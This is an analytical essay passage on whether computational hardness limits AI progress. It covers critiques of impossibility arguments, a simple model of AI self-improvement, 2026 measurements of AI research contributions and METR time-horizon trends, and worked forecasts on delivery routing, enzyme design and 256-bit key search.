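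Children's learning is better evidence against the theorem than evolution is. Children reliably learn to talk and behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. The theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including a copy of whatever a child's brain does. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst distributions, children couldn't learn it either. They presumably manage because evolution gave them a suitable inductive bias. How hard it would be for engineers to find a bias that works as well is a separate research question.

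Current language models are a more direct test of the claim. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem, both for cognition as a whole and for separate abilities such as language. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and 500 of them would continue a sentence naturally. A random guess would succeed 1% of the time, but current models nearly always succeed on ordinary text. Van Rooij and colleagues cite rigorous tests in which models behave differently from humans, but a model can differ from humans and still do better than chance.

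They could answer that success on sentences of ordinary length doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns what happens as n grows. That is true, but for the same reason the theorem can't rule out success at any particular length. A human lifetime contains a finite amount of experience. Showing that learning from it takes an "astronomical" amount of computing, as they write, would require a lower bound on the computing needed at that size, which NP-hardness doesn't provide.

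In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a different impossibility argument, one that doesn't rely on complexity theory. They say the obstacle is a lack of adequate models, because human minds and their surroundings are complex systems whose future doesn't follow the statistics of their past. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, and almost every player eventually loses nearly everything. They argue that an AI trained on past data has no guarantee of coping with a world that keeps changing.

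Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they argue that simulating a brain would require measuring the starting state of some 10^26 particles, which nobody could do. This may rule out an exact copy of a particular person's brain, but an AI need not copy anyone, just as chess programs beat Magnus Carlsen without containing a model of him. They also dismiss high benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. OpenAI also found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems it audited in a popular programming test. However, leaks can't explain a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, because no proof existed before July 2026.

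### Difficulty that rises with each improvement

Complexity classes describe how the work a problem requires grows with the size of its input, so they don't directly apply to building an AI of one fixed level of ability. The theory fits repeated improvement better. If each advance takes more work than the last, an AI that improves itself might soon reach a point where the next advance takes more work than it can do.

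Another LessWrong contributor based this worry on NP-hard problems in computer design. Laying out circuits and managing memory involve variants of the travelling salesman problem and of graph colouring, so an AI that redesigned its own hardware and software might quickly reach diminishing returns. The contributor presented this as a reason for more research rather than a refutation of rapid self-improvement, and admitted that most of the limits were conjectures.

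The argument proves less than it seems to, because a good approximate solution leaves little room for improvement, as with delivery routes. If a chip's wiring is within 5% of the shortest possible length, even a perfect solver could shorten it by only about 5%. Larger gains come from design changes, such as a different kind of chip or a better training method, and hardness theorems about wiring don't limit those.

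Naam, who argued that most real-world problems scale badly, considered the case where the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.

The example contradicts itself. If a team with intelligence 1 built an AI with intelligence 2, the same rule, applied consistently, lets that AI build one with intelligence 2 × √2, or about 2.8, in the same time. The next would reach 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. This limit assumes that each AI starts from scratch. If it instead builds on the existing design and does only the extra work, intelligence rises by 2 in each period of the same length, from 2 to 4 to 6 to 8. Naam's assumption about difficulty rules out an explosion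 in this model but not continued growth.

### A simple model of self-improvement

Suppose that capability rises in equal steps and that each step takes k times as much research effort as the one before. Suppose also that AI does the research, and that each step makes it g times faster. If the first step takes time T, then step number i + 1 takes

T × (k/g)^i.

The table shows the result when the first step takes a year and k is 2, so each step takes twice as much effort as the one before.

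| Speed-up per step (g) | Second step | Tenth step | Total for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI gives no help) | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1.5 | 16 months | 13 years | 50 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 9 days | just under 3 years |

Growth slows when g is less than k, holds steady when they are equal, and accelerates when g is greater. The required effort grows exponentially in every row, so exponential difficulty alone doesn't determine which of these happens. When g is 3, the formula gives infinitely many steps within three years, which is a sign that the model must break down at some point.

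One way it could break down is that AI can't speed up all of the work. Some experiments take a fixed time, and people may insist on making certain decisions themselves. If 1% of the original work can't go any faster, research can never become more than 100 times faster. With k = 2 and g = 3 for the other 99%, the steps get shorter at first, and the fifth takes only about four months. After that, difficulty grows faster than research speeds up, so the steps get longer. The eighth takes 16 months, and each later one takes about twice as long as the one before.

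Effort can also come from outside the AI system, as companies hire more researchers and buy more chips. The semiconductor industry has grown its research effort in this way. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Spread over some twenty doublings, that means each took about 1.15 times as much effort as the one before. The doublings still came at a fairly steady pace because the industry kept increasing its effort, so progress can stay steady as it gets harder if someone keeps funding the extra work.

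### What the record of 2026 adds

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for people to start measuring g. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill researchers often call taste. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them to keep differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

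If computing power for experiments limits research, a model that needs less than half as much has the same effect as more than doubling the supply of chips. A doubling every three months would be a sixteenfold gain in a year. But the result covers only eight tasks and one part of research. The tasks also stay the same from one model to the next, so the test measures how much better the researchers are getting, which bears on g, but not how much harder the research is getting, which bears on k.

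In a broader measure published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people may have helped with the work Claude led.

If Claude did its 26% share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). By the same formula, a 50% share would make research at most twice as fast, and a 90% share at most ten times as fast. The true effect in August could have been larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead or take on projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could have been smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

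These figures are strong evidence against the view that rising difficulty would stop AI before it could contribute much to its own development. They don't show which row of the table applies, because companies were also spending more on staff and chips, which would hide some of the rise in difficulty, and a "step" of capability has no agreed unit. To estimate k, researchers would have to track how much total effort, counting people, AI models and computing together, goes into successive improvements of the same size. If k is 1.15, as it was for chips, even modest help from AI would be enough to accelerate progress, but if k is 4, each step would have to make research at least four times faster to keep progress from slowing.

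## Using hardness results in a capability forecast

Even if engineers can keep making AI more capable, the extra capability might have little practical effect. According to premise 5, an AI gains little from doing slightly better than humans on hard problems. Complexity theory can't settle whether this is true, because its theorems concern the computing resources needed to find answers, not the benefits of having them. A forecaster has to estimate how far ahead of people an AI could get and how much difference that lead would make.

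### How large the lead can be

A hardness theorem applies to every solver, so it doesn't limit how far one solver can outperform another. Suppose a company must decide which of n projects to fund within a budget, and the only method is to try every combination. A person who checks one combination a second could handle about 25 projects in a year. A machine that checks 10^18 a second could handle about 85, which is a large lead even though both face the same growth rate. If there were a method that took n^3 steps, the person could handle about 316 projects and the machine about 316 million.

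The range of human ability is also narrow in absolute terms, according to Gwern. For example, people can repeat a list of between three and seven digits backwards. Gwern suggests that observers see everything below the human range as equally bad, so they miss the trend until a program reaches human level. In his account, the program then passes the best humans within a few years. The speed varies between games. Chess programs took about 25 years to get from the level of an English county player to beating the world champion in 1997. A Go program first beat a professional on even terms in 2015, and a program beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017.

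### What a small lead is worth

Suppose two haulage firms bid against each other for contracts of equal value, and better planning software gives one firm a 51% chance of winning each contract. Over n contracts, that firm's expected lead is 0.02n, which grows faster than the typical variation from luck, about √n. Its chance of winning more contracts than its rival is about Φ(0.02√n), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above the mean.

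| Number of contracts | Chance that the better firm wins more of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |
| 100,001 | over 99.9999% |

If the firm's edge were half as large, a 50.5% chance per contract, it would need four times as many contracts to be equally sure of finishing ahead.

After 10,001 contracts, the better firm is typically only slightly ahead, having won about 5,100 to its rival's 4,900. That small lead decides the contest if the customer then gives all future work to the leader, but if each firm just keeps what it has earned, the better one has taken in only 4% more.

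Thin profit margins can magnify such a difference. A firm whose costs are 97% of its revenue raises its profit by about a third if it cuts those costs by 1%. Compounding also magnifies small edges, but it can be slow. Gwern mentions an investor with an edge of 1% a year, who would need about 70 years to become twice as rich as a rival who started with the same amount. Premise 5 is therefore weakest where the winner takes everything or margins are thin, and stronger where rewards are proportional to performance.

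For tasks that a solver either completes or fails, a lead in speed matters only if it lets the solver handle the required problem size. The machine that found a 56-bit DES key in 1998 took 56 hours. A machine a thousand times slower would have needed more than six years, by which time the message might have been worthless. The same lead would be useless against a 128-bit key. A machine that tests 10^18 keys a second has about a 1 in 11 trillion chance of finding the key within a year, and one a thousand times faster has about a 1 in 11 billion chance.

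### Ways round a hard problem

People rarely want the answer to an NP-hard problem for its own sake. A university registrar, for example, wants an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. Deciding whether three time slots are enough is NP-complete. But if no exam shares students with more than nine others, ten slots are always enough. The registrar can take the exams in any order and put each one in the first slot where it causes no clash, since at most nine slots can cause one. By adding a few days of exams, the registrar avoids a search that a faster computer would still have to do.

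An agent can also change its surroundings so that it has less to work out. Gwern quotes a maxim attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a fruit grower who can't forecast a frost a month ahead can put heaters in the orchard.

Codebreakers often reach their goal without breaking a cipher. Gwern lists methods used by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed, including intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in the hardware and tapping private cables between Google's data centres. Neither requires a faster way to factor numbers. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

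In some cases there is no way round:

- A disk is encrypted with a random 256-bit key, and a fire has destroyed the only copy of the key. There is nobody to persuade and nothing to steal.
- An inspector has to certify a chip that is already in millions of phones. Its designers could once have made it easier to check, but the inspector can't.
- A mathematician wants to know the Ramsey number R(5,5). A cleverer proof might avoid a long search, but the answer to an easier question won't do.

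In the first two cases, events or other people have fixed the instance. In the third, the answer itself is the goal.

### Six questions for a hardness claim

When someone argues that hardness rules out a particular achievement, a forecaster can ask:

1. Which exact problem did someone prove hard? The theorem may cover a simplified model of the task, or a far more general problem.
2. At what size does the task occur? The useful figure is how long the best programs take at that size, not the number of possibilities.
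3. Has anyone proved the bound, or is it a conjecture? A proof of NP-hardness doesn't show that a problem needs exponential time.
4. Are typical instances hard? The best evidence comes from running several good solvers on real instances.
5. Does a near miss count? If it does, the forecaster should find out how close existing methods get.
6. Can anyone change the task? This depends on what the agent wants the answer for.

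A single answer can defeat the claim, but all six questions are worth asking because the answers often show that a forecast is ambiguous.

### Forecast: AI will find the best worldwide delivery schedule

The relevant problem is vehicle routing, in which a fleet has to serve a set of addresses at the lowest total cost. It is NP-hard because with a single van it becomes the travelling salesman problem. Carriers deliver hundreds of millions of parcels a day, which is thousands of times the 85,900 stops in the largest tour solved exactly. Routes for a fleet are also harder to plan than a single tour, and exact methods have often failed with only a few hundred addresses.

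The other answers are more encouraging. Nobody has proved that vehicle routing needs exponential time. Typical instances also have helpful structure. Vans in Lima and Oslo barely affect one another, so most of the world's schedule splits into local pieces that a planner can improve separately. A near-optimal schedule is almost as useful as the best one, which would be out of date as soon as another customer placed an order. Carriers can also change the task, for example by delivering to parcel lockers so that one stop can replace fifty.

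An AI is therefore very unlikely to find a worldwide schedule and prove that no other is cheaper. But hardness is almost no reason to doubt that an AI could produce a much cheaper schedule than today's. A larger obstacle is that competing carriers would have to share their orders and vans.

### Forecast: AI will design a new enzyme

In 2002 Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that one form of protein design is NP-hard. In their problem, the protein's backbone is fixed, and the designer has to choose the amino acids along it that give the lowest possible energy. An enzyme designer wants a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and the lowest-energy choice may not do that.

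A chain of 200 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, has about 10^260 possible sequences, but the share that work matters more than the total. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about 6 trillion random proteins for ones that bind to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, and estimated that about 1 in 10^11 did. Speeding up a reaction is harder than binding to a molecule, so working enzymes are probably rarer. Still, a designer needs only one of many possible solutions. No theorem shows that finding one takes exponential time, and evolution has produced thousands of enzymes without foresight.

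An imperfect design can also be useful. In 2008 David Baker's group at the University of Washington and colleagues reported new enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform. They then made one more than 200 times as efficient by repeatedly mutating it and keeping the best variants. If a reaction proves too difficult, a chemist may be able to make the same product through a different reaction.

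The forecast has already come true. In 2023 Baker's group used deep learning to design new luciferases, enzymes that produce light. A more informative forecast would name a reaction and a target speed. Whether it came true would depend mainly on how well the designers understood the reaction and how many designs a laboratory could test, and the NP-hardness theorem gives little information about either.

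### Forecast: AI will recover a 256-bit key by search

This forecast specifies both the problem and the method, so we can calculate the problem's difficulty by counting the guesses required. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a search has to try half of them on average.

Physical limits make such a search hopeless at this size. In 1961 Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit. Even at the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit for each possible key would take as much energy as 25 billion stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this energy requirement, but it would still have to try the keys. A quantum computer using Grover's method would need about 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second.

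Nobody has ruled out a shortcut for this or any other practical cipher. A shortcut would not count as recovering the key by search, but the possibility of one would matter a great deal if the forecast allowed any method.

If keys are chosen at random, a typical key is as hard to find as any other. If a program instead derived the key from one of the ten billion most common passwords, an attacker could search only those passwords. A nearly correct guess at a random key is useless, and the words "by search" exclude stealing the key or persuading someone to reveal it. The forecast is about as certain to be false as any forecast about AI can be.

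### Forecasting from trends

Most forecasters of AI capabilities extend past trends instead of starting from theorems. One of the best-known trends comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

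*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year of tenfold growth would raise that to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

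A simple model shows how horizons can grow without any improvement at solving NP-hard problems. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. A 27-hour horizon then implies a chance of about 2.5% per hour, because 0.975^27 is about one-half. A 270-hour horizon implies about 0.26%. In this model, longer projects require a lower rate of fatal mistakes but don't require larger searches.

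The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

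Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

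A forecaster also has to decide which growth rate to extend. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls allowing for some acceleration and predicting in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, but the two are not directly comparable because the November figure comes from harder tasks.

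Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, whose complexity argument Gwern criticised, now bases his doubts on data from AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how Naam inferred the horizons, since they were not METR's direct measurements. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would amount to about a year and a half of progress. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be longer.

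*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen quickly, by about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents. Costs fell more slowly on game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold a year. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Applying the 13-fold average to a score first reached years ago would therefore overstate future savings.

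Buyers may not see these savings in their bills. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Both findings can be true because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many customers switch to newer models that generate more text before answering.

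### How trends and theorems fit together

A hardness theorem describes how the work needed to solve a problem depends on the size of its input. METR's trend tracks how the length of tasks that models can complete changes over time, and Epoch AI's tracks how the cost of reaching a given score changes. Neither trend measures input size, so a rise in METR's time horizon from 27 to 270 hours would not show that models could solve larger instances of any NP-hard problem, and it could not refute a theorem about those problems.

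Progress on an exponentially hard problem can still follow a steady trend. In the earlier password example, the longest password a computer could guess grew by one bit every two years, even though each extra bit doubled the work.

The trends don't follow from the theorems either. Complexity theory doesn't predict how fast companies build data centres or how often researchers find better training methods. If investment in AI had stopped in 2024, that would have changed the trends greatly without making any theorem false.

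The theorems do show that adding computing power helps little with some problems. If the computing available for a search that takes 2^n steps grew 13-fold in a year, the largest n the search could handle would rise by log₂ 13, or about 3.7.

Even that is generous, because most of the 13-fold saving does not come from cheaper computing. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. A dollar therefore buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, which adds only about 0.6 to n.

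For many other tasks, trends are more informative than a complexity class. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. By definition, solutions to problems in NP can also be checked quickly, so many NP-hard problems have a property that makes AI easier to train. A program can calculate the cost of a proposed delivery schedule almost instantly, but testing an enzyme takes laboratory work, so progress in software is a weaker guide to progress in enzyme design.

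Progress on tasks that require judgment is harder to predict from these trends. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has a known complexity class that would explain the difficulty.

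For key search, by contrast, the arithmetic should override any trend. If computing power grew 13-fold every year, a machine that now takes two weeks to search all 80-bit keys would have a successor by about 2074 that could search all 256-bit keys in the same time. But Landauer's limit rules out such a search on ordinary computers.
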